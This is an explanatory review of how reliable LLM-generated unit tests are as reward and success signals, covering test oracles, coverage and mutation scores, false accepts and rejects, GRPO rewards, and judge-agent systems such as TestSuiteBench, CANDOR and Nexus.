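# LLM judges and the reliability of automatically generated unit tests as reward and success signals

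## What a generated test must get right, and how it becomes a reward

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code, usually a single function, on chosen inputs and checks the result. Programmers have long written unit tests to catch mistakes early and to detect when a later change breaks working code. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of these tests. The test results often determine whether a program counts as correct, both when a company trains a model to write code and when a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) submits its work. Generated tests sometimes fail a correct program or pass an incorrect one, so some developers add a judge agent, another language model that reviews the tests and sends them back for revision or discards them.

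### The input and the oracle

A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, unless it also divides by 100, in which case it must divide by 400 as well. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use this rule as the running example in their review of 83 studies, and it works well here too. Suppose a programmer remembers only the first part of it:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

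def test_1900():
    assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
```

The test has an input, 1900, and an *oracle*, the part that specifies the correct result, which here is the assertion that the function returns `False`. The function returns `True`, so the test correctly fails. Tests for larger programs also need setup, such as a filled database or a stand-in for a network connection, but they still have an input and an oracle.

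The value `False` cannot have come from this code, because running the function on 1900 gives `True` and nothing in the function marks that answer as a mistake. The oracle has to specify what the program should do, and code shows only what it does. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues from before LLMs wrote tests, calls the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from incorrect behaviour the test oracle problem. It describes the "ground truth" as a perfect oracle that always gives the right answer, and concedes that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. In practice, researchers use "ground truth" to mean trusted evidence of correctness, such as official tests, expert labels or a *reference solution*, which is a program or patch that they take to be correct.

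An expected value would naturally come from a specification, a description of what the program is supposed to do. But specifications are often incomplete, and Barr and colleagues note that practitioners often write none. Mughal and Bilal count seven things an expected value can rest on. For the year 1900 in a leap-year test, these would be the written calendar rule, the current code, an earlier version of the code, a separate implementation, a criterion that a person supplies, the model's own knowledge, or the fact that the program did not crash. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach a verdict with no specification. That is probably harmless for leap years, because any current model can reproduce the rule, but much less so for a company's refund policy, which a model can only guess without the policy document.

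The most tempting substitute is the code's own output. *YATE* (2025) describes a tool that repairs failing tests, partly by replacing a wrong-looking number or string in an assertion with whatever the program returned. Such a repair would change `False` to `True` in the test above, and the test would pass. This makes sense for *regression testing*, where the developer trusts the current code and wants to know if a later version behaves differently. But it can't show whether the current code is right, because the expected value comes from the code being tested.

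Models make the same substitution without any repair tool. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) describe a Java method that should compare two pieces of text by their contents. A faulty version returned false whenever the two texts were stored in different types of object. A model shown the correct code wrote a test asserting that the two texts were equal, but when it was shown the faulty code with the same prompt template, it asserted that they were not.

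Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past code changes from three open-source Python projects, inserted small faults that each project's own tests missed, and had a model write tests from the faulty code. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the original version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. A developer would get none of these fault-revealing tests from existing generators, which keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given. The researchers could count some only because they also kept tests that still failed after six rounds of refinement. The faults were artificial, so the exact shares may not carry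 over to real bugs, but under that acceptance rule, fault-revealing tests seem unlikely to outnumber fault-enforcing ones.

### Running is the easy part

A correct expected value is one of several properties a test can have. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish five of them in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, using the example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list without changing the original.

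To run, a test must compile and find the libraries it needs. Its input must also be allowed by the specification. If the specification promises a list of numbers, a test that supplies a mixture of numbers and words is invalid, whatever result it expects. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out that an expected value recorded from a real run can be consistent and still be meaningless, because the specification never covered that input. According to *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming contest problems, many tests in the older CodeContests dataset break the constraints of their own problems and so fail correct solutions.

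A generated test must have the correct expected value, and it must also catch faults. Suppose a function is required to return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list will pass a function that also reorders the original, even though every assertion in the test is correct.

Finally, the test must accept every permitted solution. Suppose the list holds customer records, the task is to sort them by age, and two customers are both 40. If the specification does not say which of them comes first, a test that requires one order will reject a correct program that produces the other. This error is easy to overlook because the reference solution happens to produce the required order and passes. Strictly, a *valid test* is one that every correct solution passes, but most studies can check only that the reference solution passes.

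Compilers and test runners help with the first property far more than with the others. In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that feedback from compiling and running tests makes the tests executable, but its effect on oracles and fault detection varies. They also warn against deleting every test that fails on the current code, since some fail because the code is wrong.

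### Coverage and mutation score

Researchers rarely have a large stock of known right and wrong programs, so they usually grade tests by a proxy. *Code coverage* is the share of the code that runs while the tests run, counted in lines, statements or branches (the alternative paths at an "if"). It leaves out the oracle entirely. A complete leap-year function fits on one line:

```python
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
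```

A single call with any year executes that line, so a test can reach 100% line coverage without checking the answer. Coverage can also undervalue good tests. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) generated 571 tests that each caught an inserted fault that no existing test caught. Keeping only the tests that added line coverage would have discarded 277 of them.

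*Mutation score* measures more directly whether tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with a deliberately inserted fault. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Deleting `or year % 400 == 0` from the line above gives a mutant that is wrong only for years divisible by 400, such as 2000. Tests for 1900, 2023 and 2024 all pass on it, so it survives, and the developer can see that a test for a year like 2000 is missing.

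Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Changing `year % 400` to `year % 16` in a leap-year function looks like a fault, but a year divisible by 100 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400, so the function gives the same answer for every year. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent to the original. No algorithm can identify all of them, so a score below 100% does not necessarily mean there is a gap in the tests.

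The larger omission is that mutation score does not penalize tests for rejecting correct programs, so a test that fails on every program kills every mutant. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards tests that fail on the reference program before computing the score. In that study, 88% of the agent-written tests passed this check, but the best agent's tests killed only about 55% of the mutants. The check requires a reference program, which new software does not have.

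To test how well the proxies predict the detection of real bugs, Zhao and colleagues generated over 100,000 tests with 11 models for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. When the models saw the corrected code, average branch coverage and mutation score each had a correlation of about 0.86, across models, with the share of bugs detected. Among test suites (collections of tests) from a single model, the correlations were weak. The proxies can therefore help to choose a model, but they are little help in deciding which of its suites to trust. When the models saw the buggy code, coverage was no longer informative even for comparing models. Mutation analysis did not apply, because it starts from tests that pass on the code at hand and so excludes every test that exposes the bug. Judging a freshly written program is closer to the buggy-code case, since the program may well be wrong.

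### False accepts and false rejects

When the tests have to deliver a verdict on a program, there are four possible outcomes.

| | All tests pass | At least one test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | right verdict | false reject |
| Incorrect solution | false accept | right verdict |

A test suite can pass a wrong solution or fail a correct one, and the literature has no settled names for these two errors. *AetherCode* treats a test suite as a classifier for correct solutions, so a "false positive" there is an incorrect solution that passes. In bug-hunting, a positive is a reported bug, so a "false positive" is a failure with no real defect behind it. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes both usages, describing a benchmark that applies the term to faulty programs that pass and a Google report on automated bug-finding that applies it to false alarms. Calling the first error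 a *false accept* and the second a *false reject* avoids the confusion. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only right behaviour and complete if it accepts all right behaviour, so a false accept violates soundness and a false reject violates completeness.

The false-reject and false-accept rates need to be reported together, because a test suite can avoid all false rejects by passing every solution, or all false accepts by failing every solution. *AetherCode* reports no errors of either kind on its collection of more than 30,000 human-written solutions, but not all of its tests were generated automatically. 67 "competitive programmers" were recruited to write additional tests for wrong solutions that the generated tests had passed.

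Small error rates in single tests add up quickly. Take an invented suite of 20 tests, each valid with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are valid is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Nearly two thirds of such suites contain a test that fails some correct solution. For nine suites in ten to have no such test, each test would have to be valid about 99.5% of the time. These figures assume that errors in different tests are independent. In practice, a model that misreads a specification will tend to repeat the mistake across several tests, so more suites should be free of invalid tests than these figures imply, and the remaining suites should each contain more of them.

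A second invented example concerns what a pass is worth. Suppose 30% of candidate programs are correct, and a suite accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. Out of all candidates, 27% are correct and pass, and 14% are incorrect and pass. The probability that a passing candidate is correct is then

$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.14} \approx 0.66.$$

A third of the accepted programs are wrong, although the suite looks decent on both rates. This share also depends heavily on how many of the candidates are correct. On a harder task where only 5% of them are, the fraction of accepted programs that are correct falls to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.19), or about 19%, so a pass is the weakest evidence of correctness on tasks that a model can barely do.

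### From a pass to a reward

Developers use test results in several ways. They generate many candidate programs and keep the one that does best on the tests, and they train models on the results. An agent runs tests on its own work to decide whether it has finished. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks on which a model's program passes the tests.

An invalid test that fails every candidate does no harm when the aim is to pick the best one, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. In training, the same test can make the task useless. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens a model's behaviour according to a number called the *reward*, which for code is commonly 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, a single test of this kind gives every candidate a 0, including correct ones.

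A common training method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts, helped to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The method then computes an *advantage* for each attempt by comparing it with the rest of its group:

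$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If one of the two passes is a false accept, it gets the same +1.7 as the real solution, and training strengthens whatever produced the wrong program. If an invalid test instead rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and so is every advantage. *RePO* (2025) describes this loss of signal for tasks that are too easy or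 too hard, and an invalid test can make a moderately difficult task look impossible.

### What a judge agent has to go on

A *judge agent* is a language model that assesses tests or solutions, often with tools to read files and run code. Foster and colleagues used a judge without such tools to detect equivalent mutants. They showed the model two versions of a class (a unit of code) and asked whether the two would always behave identically. When the judge labeled a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%.

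Judging tests is less clear-cut, and depends heavily on what the judge is shown. A judge given the specification and the tests can compare each expected value with the specification, but has to guess where the specification doesn't determine the value. A reference solution helps fill these gaps, but the judge may mistake an incidental choice in it for a requirement. Execution results show where a test and a program disagree, but as Liang and colleagues point out, a failed assertion may be due to the test, the program, the environment or the interpretation of the requirement.

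Mughal and Bilal use "LLM as a judge" to name only the mechanism that produces a verdict. The reason to trust the verdict has to come from the evidence that supports it. A judge with no specification or reference solution can rely only on its own knowledge, and if the same model also wrote the test, it may well repeat the misreading that made the test wrong. Liang and colleagues suggest that a checker with access to an independent source adds real evidence even when the underlying model is the same.

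A judge that filters tests can also make mistakes, either keeping invalid tests or discarding valid ones. Chu and colleagues describe VALTEST, a trained classifier that removes tests it predicts to be invalid. Stricter settings can increase the share of remaining tests that are valid, but they can also lower the mutation score, because some of the discarded tests were valid and caught faults.

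## Agents writing whole test suites from a specification: TestSuiteBench

Filtering can remove bad tests but can't add missing ones. Egashira and colleagues released TestSuiteBench in October 2026 to measure how much is missing when a coding agent writes an application's complete test suite from only a written specification. Earlier benchmarks mostly covered writing tests for a single function, file or bug fix. The reference suites average 944 tests per application, and an agent gets up to six hours to write its own suite.

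The 165 applications are open-source command-line programs, including the database SQLite and the code-search tool ast-grep. A test runs the program with certain options and files and checks what it prints or writes. Such a test exercises much more code than a unit test in the strict sense. Agents wrote both the reference suites and the suites under evaluation.

### Making faults that only one test catches

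The applications and their tests come from an earlier benchmark, *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild existing programs and uses tests to grade the results. To create the tests, Yang, Lieret and colleagues had another agent run each original program on varied inputs, with access to its source code and existing tests, and turn the observed behaviour into assertions. They discarded tests that gave inconsistent results on the original program or that a dummy program could pass. The expected values therefore record what the program does, which is acceptable here because the original program, bugs included, defines what counts as correct.

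Egashira and colleagues had an agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, write a specification of 10 to 50 sections from these tests. In a trial run, an agent then built the program from the specification and wrote tests for it. A judge agent decided whether the specification was to blame for each failure, and could run the reference implementation to check. To claim that the specification contradicted the program, the judge had to quote the offending sentence, and the verdict counted only if that sentence appeared word for word in the specification. This stops the judge from inventing its evidence, although it can still misread a real sentence. Where the specification was at fault, the researchers had it revised.

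To create the mutants, a matching algorithm first picked reference tests that check the requirements in each section of the specification. It used no test for more than one mutant and favoured tests tied to few other sections. An agent then edited a copy of the source code to break one requirement, aiming to make the chosen test fail while every other reference test still passed. If a mutant did not achieve this, the agent saw the results and tried to repair it. This produced 12,130 mutants, about 74 per application, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test.

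An agent can reach that goal by a shortcut that makes the mutant useless. For example, one reference test for Hostctl, a tool for managing a computer's list of host names, adds three domains. Without further instructions, the agent produced a mutant that misbehaved only if the three domains had exactly the names in that test. A tester working from the specification would choose those names only by luck. The researchers therefore told the agent to change the underlying logic, and the new mutant kept only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

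To score a generated suite, the researchers run it three times on the reference implementation. The validity rate is the share of tests that pass, and only those tests count towards the mutation score. An invalid test therefore lowers the validity rate but doesn't affect the mutation score.

### Mostly valid tests, many surviving mutants

The study covered six agents, running GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Averaged over all six agents, 88% of the tests were valid. Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score, 55.5%, and four of the six agents scored below 40%.

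The researchers also searched four agents' logs for signs of experiments. An agent with no program to test can draft one and run its tests on the draft, or even make its own mutants.

| Agent | Mutation score | Applications (of 165) where it built a draft program | Applications where it made mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 149 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 102 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 4 | 0 |
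| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 58 | 4 |

Opus ran the most experiments, which could explain part of its lead, but Sol ran hardly any and still beat DeepSeek. Opus also wrote about as many tests as the reference suites contain, while the other agents generally wrote fewer. Combining the suites of several agents helps only a little. Opus alone killed 54% of the pooled mutants, and adding the suites from Gemini and Sol raised this to 59%.

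At a validity rate of 88%, the invalid tests do little harm in this benchmark, but they would do a lot of harm if the suites were used as a reward. On a subset of 30 applications, Sol wrote 3,789 tests, of which 86.7% were valid, leaving roughly 17 invalid tests per application. Under an all-or-nothing reward, even the reference implementation would score 0 on a suite like that.

The agents did much better at writing programs from the same specifications. Their implementations passed 82% of the reference tests on average, and the best agent's passed 93%. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software that they can't verify.

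These percentages measure different things, though. An implementation that fails 18% of 944 tests fails about 170 of them, while a typical mutant fails one. A suite that misses most of the mutants might still expose most of the agents' own faulty programs, unless the agent misread the specification in the same way when writing the program and the tests. Checking this would require running the generated suites on those programs. A full mutation score is also hard to reach, because the mutants were made to fail particular reference tests, and the agent that first wrote those tests could read the source code and run the program.

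I would still expect some gap between building and testing on a fairer comparison.

A loop over a list of files handles two files as well as one, so a programmer can satisfy the requirement without thinking about the second file. A tester, however, has to think of that case and write a test for it.

### Sol with the reference program at hand

The agents' main difficulty seems to be deciding what to test, rather than working out the correct output from the specification. TestSuiteBench checked whether uncertainty about the right answer made agents avoid difficult cases by also giving Sol the reference executable, which let it run commands to look up almost any expected output. Sol's validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so it still missed most of the faults. The control covers only Sol, which rarely experimented of its own accord. An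 agent like Opus might make more use of the executable.

The surviving mutants support the same conclusion. The `run` command of ast-grep searches for a pattern in one or more files, and one mutant ignores the second file. Opus wrote a test with two files and caught the fault. Sol tested the command only with single files, so all its tests passed. Another ast-grep mutant misses `await` expressions in JavaScript, but only when the user names no file and the tool searches the current directory. These conditions are ordinary, but neither agent tested them together. Opus tested `await` only in Python and on a named file, and Sol never tested it, so the mutant survived both suites.

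Some misses happen because the assertion is too loose, even when the test uses the right input and the agent has access to the right answer. One mutant of ast-grep returns a completion script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for one for the Elvish shell. Opus did request the Elvish script, but it checked only that the output was long and mentioned the tool's commands, which is also true of the Zsh script.

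The tests still depend heavily on the quality of the specification. For the subset of 30 applications, which all have extensive official documentation, the researchers gave Sol that documentation instead of their own specification. It wrote 40% fewer tests, the validity rate fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of the drop in mutation score is expected, because the mutants break requirements from the detailed specification, and the official documentation may not mention them all. But Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications are far more detailed than typical documentation, so the main results may overestimate how well agents would do in practice.

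### Ordinary inputs and normal paths

Models also favour simple cases when they can read the code. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions using four prompting strategies, which produced 14,320 tests. Their framework, BlindSpotEval, lists the cases that each function's parameters and branches require and checks which of them the tests cover.

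At an earlier stage, 19.7% of the tests failed to compile or run successfully. Because of these failures and placeholder files with no real test in them, the researchers had to exclude 65% of the output from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, but only 13% of the output from GPT-5.4. About 4% of all tests (623) failed because an assertion disagreed with the reference implementation.

Among the tests that ran, coverage was best where the code or the parameter type made the options explicit. If a parameter could be true or false, the tests tried each value about 93% of the time. They tried an empty string or collection in only 38.8% of the cases that called for one, null (Java's marker for a missing object) in 34.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. Tests for a separate set of simple functions also covered negative and empty inputs poorly, so complexity alone doesn't explain the pattern.

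The researchers found a similar pattern in the paths that the tests checked. When they disabled the code in `catch` blocks, which handle errors, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time. The tests detected 31% of the same changes to the default branch of a `switch` statement, which runs when no listed case applies. Assertions about returned values were stronger overall, but the tests detected only a third of cases where the researchers replaced a returned object with one of the same type but with default contents. Opus missed the wrong completion script in much the same way.

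Some of these omissions may be justified. BlindSpotEval requires a null test for every parameter that can hold an object, even if the function isn't specified to handle null, and a test that checks for particular behaviour in that case could reject a correct program. The tool also couldn't determine the value of 29% of the arguments, so true coverage may be somewhat higher. Requiring GPT-5.4 to plan its tests first raised its coverage of null cases from 33% with a plain prompt to 66%.

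### What a mutation score of 55% means

Models get much higher mutation scores on other benchmarks. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 Python classes. Average scores were between 90% and 96% among the suites that ran. These models are older than the ones in TestSuiteBench, but they had an easier task. They could read the code, each suite covered a single class, and the mutants came from a tool that makes small mechanical edits, such as swapping one comparison operator for another. Mutation scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same mutants, so these scores can't be compared directly with those from TestSuiteBench.

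It is also unclear how closely the mutants in TestSuiteBench resemble real bugs. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites evidence that mutants written by language models behave more like real bugs than mechanical ones do. But TestSuiteBench selects faults that almost no reference tests detect, and many real bugs are presumably cruder. Egashira and colleagues say their mutants need not reflect the distribution of real faults.

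The best evidence on whether mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs is the Java study by Zhao and colleagues, which found a correlation of about 0.86 between the two across models. The study was a replication of earlier work that dealt mainly with tests written by people. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes reported that coverage only weakly predicts how well a suite kills mutants when suites of the same size are compared. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues found much the same for mutation scores and real bugs. Zhao and colleagues found that suite size mattered much less with generated tests. When they cut every suite to 3, 5 or 10 tests, the correlation across models was still between 0.70 and 0.83.

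They suggest that the difference comes from how the suites were built. The earlier studies drew tests at random from a whole project, so a larger suite automatically covered more of the program. Zhao and colleagues used suites written for a single method, whose size depends largely on how much there is to test. TestSuiteBench looks more like the earlier studies, because its suites cover whole applications and agents tend to score higher when their suites are closer in size to the reference suite. Some of the difference between agents may therefore reflect how many tests they wrote.

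Zhao and colleagues also calculated the mutation score as a share of only the mutants whose code the tests ran. This version correlated less strongly with bug detection (0.49), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Much of the ordinary score's predictive value may therefore come from whether the tests reach the faulty code at all, which fits the evidence from TestSuiteBench that choosing inputs is the harder part.

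Applying these findings to TestSuiteBench takes some extrapolation. The correlations across models rest on 13 model configurations, all of which had seen the code, and Zhao and colleagues leave tests written from specifications to future work. Their results give some support to ranking agents by mutation score when the differences are large, as between Opus and DeepSeek, but the 0.2-point difference between Gemini and Sol is meaningless. The results also don't support reading Opus's 55.5% as the share of real bugs it would catch.

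## Correcting expected values by panel discussion: CANDOR

The agents in TestSuiteBench worked from a detailed specification and had no program to copy. Most test generators start from the code instead. Zhao and colleagues reviewed earlier evaluations of LLM-written tests and found that all of them gave the model the code under test as its main input. Older tools also started from the code and relied on it being correct. *Hallucination to Consensus* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CANDOR, a system for Java in which language models both write and judge the tests. CANDOR also begins with the code, but several models then check each expected value against a written description of what the code should do.

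### Tests that copy a program's faults

A model that reads faulty code can write tests that enforce the fault, because the easiest way to find an expected value is to trace the code on the chosen input. If that input triggers the fault, the traced value is wrong.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 11 models. The study used five kinds of prompt: a task description alone, the description with correct code, the description with incorrect code, and each version of the code alone. For the standard programming exercises, the incorrect code came from real failed attempts by language models. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 80.4% of the tests were correct when the prompt contained the description and correct code, but only 57.1% were correct when the code was incorrect. Both prompts contained the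 same description, so having the right information did not stop the models from following the code. The share of bugs that the tests detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%.

Detection was much lower on 41 examples from real projects. Models detected 13.5% of the bugs when they saw the corrected code and 7.1% when they saw the buggy code. The lower figure is the relevant one because a developer looking for an unknown bug has only the buggy code. The sample is small and the models are old, but the later studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Charoosaei and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Huang and colleagues conclude that generated tests are better suited to protecting mature code from later mistakes than to checking new code. They also found that descriptions improved bug detection by 34% and that models were less easily misled by incorrect code they had written themselves.

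### From the code to the panel

CANDOR divides the work among eight kinds of agent, each a language model with its own prompt. The Panelists run on a reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, and the others run on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Agent | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Initializer | the code, the last failed test file and its errors | a small test file that runs |
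| Planner | the code, the lines not yet covered, the current tests | a list of new cases to test |
| Tester | the code, the plan, the Inspector's feedback | new tests with tentative expected values |
| Inspector | the code, errors from running the tests | a diagnosis and a suggested fix |
| Requirement Engineer | the description | a list of requirements, and a formal specification where possible |
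| Panelist (three) | the description, the requirements, the tests | a reasoned verdict on each expected value |
| Interpreter (three) | one Panelist's reasoning, the tests | a short, structured version of the verdict |
| Curator | the three verdicts, the tests | the final expected value |

The Initializer's job is mainly to get the syntax right, and its file rarely has more than three tests. CANDOR compiles and runs the file and returns any errors. If the file still doesn't work after three attempts, CANDOR abandons that method. Otherwise, the Planner, Tester and Inspector add tests in a loop that ends when coverage reaches a set threshold or after three attempts.

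Up to this point, no agent has seen the description. The Requirement Engineer and the Panelists see the description but not the code, so they can copy the code's faults only through the expected values they are checking. Despite the name "panel discussion", the Panelists reach their verdicts independently. The Curator then compares their reasoning and decides in a single pass.

CANDOR uses Interpreters because the reasoning model took too long to finish. It often found the right value early and then kept reconsidering it, sometimes for more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and a single test file could take hours. Xu and colleagues therefore cut each Panelist off at 2,000 tokens and had an Interpreter extract the answer from the Panelist's output.

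Their running example is a function that changes some of the numbers in a list and returns the sum. It should square a number if its index (its position, counting from zero) is a multiple of 3, cube it if the index is a multiple of 4 but not of 3, and otherwise leave it alone. Rewritten in Python, the faulty code does this for each number `x` at index `i`:

```python
if i % 3 == 0:
    total += x ** 2
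elif i % 4 == 0 and i % 3 == 0:    # should be i % 3 != 0
    total += x ** 3
else:
    total += x
```

The middle branch never runs, because the first branch has already taken every multiple of 3. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the description requires the function to square the 1 and the 4 and cube the 5:

$$1 + 2 + 3 + 16 + 125 = 147.$$

The faulty code leaves the 5 unchanged and returns 27.

The Planner specified the right case, a list with an index that is a multiple of 4 but not of 3. The Tester chose a suitable input but wrote 27 as the expected value. The Inspector noticed a missing import but did not flag the 27, because it was comparing the test with code that returns 27. The panel worked from the description and changed the value to 147, so the test now correctly fails on the faulty code.

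### Three opinions and a vote

Xu and colleagues evaluated CANDOR on 160 programs from HumanEvalJava and on solutions to 100 LeetCode problems, half medium and half hard. They also made three mutants of each program to test CANDOR on faulty code. An expected value counted as correct if it agreed with the original program.

Between 89% and 93% of the expected values were correct on the original programs. For the medium LeetCode programs, 91.1% were correct on mutants and 93.0% on the originals, so faults in the code reduced accuracy only slightly.

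The main comparison was with TOGLL, a smaller model fine-tuned to write assertions. For fairness, both systems wrote expected values for the same inputs, which came from EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for inputs with high coverage. CANDOR's smallest lead was 21.1 percentage points (82.3% against 61.2%), on mutants of the medium LeetCode programs. Xu and colleagues consider the comparison biased against CANDOR because TOGLL had extra training. But TOGLL also ran without the separate method signatures that its best configuration uses, and it did poorly on Java features newer than its training data. Some of the gap is therefore due to a poor match between TOGLL and these programs.

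We can learn more about the panel from the experiments that removed parts of CANDOR. This table gives the percentage of correct expected values on the original programs.

| Version | HumanEvalJava | LeetCode, medium | LeetCode, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the Curator | 89.6 | 91.0 | 87.7 |
| No Requirement Engineer | 88.2 | 92.3 | 87.3 |
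| One Panelist, no Curator | 82.4 | 85.5 | 82.7 |

The full panel scores 7 to 9 points higher than a single Panelist. A simple majority vote accounts for roughly three quarters of that gain, and the Curator adds only 1.4 to 2 points over the vote. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking three times, which makes sense because the Panelists clearly disagreed in over 70% of cases. In one of these, a Panelist had confused the maximum of a list with the minimum.

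However, a vote can remove only the mistakes that vary between attempts. All three Panelists are the same model with the same instructions, so they may well agree on the wrong reading of an ambiguous description.

Voting does worse when the candidates come from different methods. In *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had three agents write assertions for human-written tests of 112 real Java bugs. One agent completed the code, another imitated the most similar existing test, and the third reasoned step by step. When a judge chose among their assertions, 60.1% of the tests passed and they detected 46.3% of the bugs. With a vote, the figures were 44.7% and 37.5%. Voting missed 14 bugs that only one of the three agents could detect. The judge also made mistakes. Compared with always using the step-by-step agent, it turned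 129 failures into passes but 40 passes into failures.

Even there, the judge mattered less than the step that analyses the code to decide which values a test should check. Without this step, the system detected no bugs. Adding it to ChatAssert, an earlier assertion generator without a judge, raised that tool's detection rate from 37.3% to 48.2%, slightly above the rate of the full system with its judge.

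CANDOR's results come from favourable conditions. It handles only methods that don't depend on other classes in a project or on outside libraries, so it is far from able to review tests for whole repositories. The problem descriptions are also unusually clear, which Xu and colleagues suggest is why the Requirement Engineer made so little difference. The problems are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Mutating the code does not remove this concern, because the Panelists never see the code and the description stays the same. The models are also old, and stronger ones would probably make fewer of the mistakes that voting removes.

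### Judging a test without running anything

The Panelists can only read and reason. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models do this on harder problems. It includes 840 pairs of tests for programming contest problems, with one correct and one incorrect test in each pair. The inputs come from an existing dataset, and three models from Anthropic and Google wrote the expected outputs. The judge sees the problem statement and both tests, and must pick the correct one without running any code.

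Guessing would give 50%. The best of the 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 77.3%. Many others scored close to 50%, including models trained specifically as judges, such as Prometheus-14B (49.3%) and Skywork-Critic-70B (49.2%). Reasoning models generally did much better. Judging tests was harder than picking the correct one of two programs or two bug fixes, perhaps because a test gives the judge little to examine.

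Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the two candidates. Swapping them changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points across the benchmark's tasks. Jiang and colleagues reduced the effect on the scores by having the judges compare every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

A Panelist in CANDOR has a harder task in one respect than a judge comparing two programs, because it judges a single expected value and can't rely on exactly one of two being correct. When Jiang and colleagues had judges score programs separately instead of comparing them, about half of the pairs tied. But they used contest problems, which are harder than most of CANDOR's programs, and newer models would probably score higher on both.

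### Running a candidate program

A model that works out an expected value in text can understand the problem and still get the arithmetic wrong. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) address this in *Nexus* by adding code execution to the discussion. In a preliminary check of tests written by GPT-4.1-nano, they found that wrong expected values caused about 80% or more of the errors on each of seven benchmarks, and invalid inputs caused the rest.

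Nexus gets a description and a fixed input, and must supply the expected output. One of its four panelists checks the value against the written requirements, and another looks for special cases. A third checks general properties, such as whether a sorted list still contains the same items. The fourth works out a plausible algorithm and traces it step by step. A Curator combines their views. A model then writes a program from the description, and Nexus runs the tests on it. If a test fails, a model uses the error and the program to revise the expected value. This repeats until the test passes, with a limit of five rounds in the main experiments.

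The following table shows the percentage of correct expected values with GPT-4.1-mini. TestEval is a benchmark for test generation, and LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems.

| Method | HumanEval | TestEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 80.2 | 55.2 | 45.6 |
| CANDOR | 92.0 | 66.5 | 46.3 |
| Nexus, discussion only | 91.7 | 59.1 | 45.4 |
| Nexus, execution and repair only | 85.2 | 73.4 | 54.1 |
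| Nexus, complete | 93.7 | 80.9 | 56.7 |

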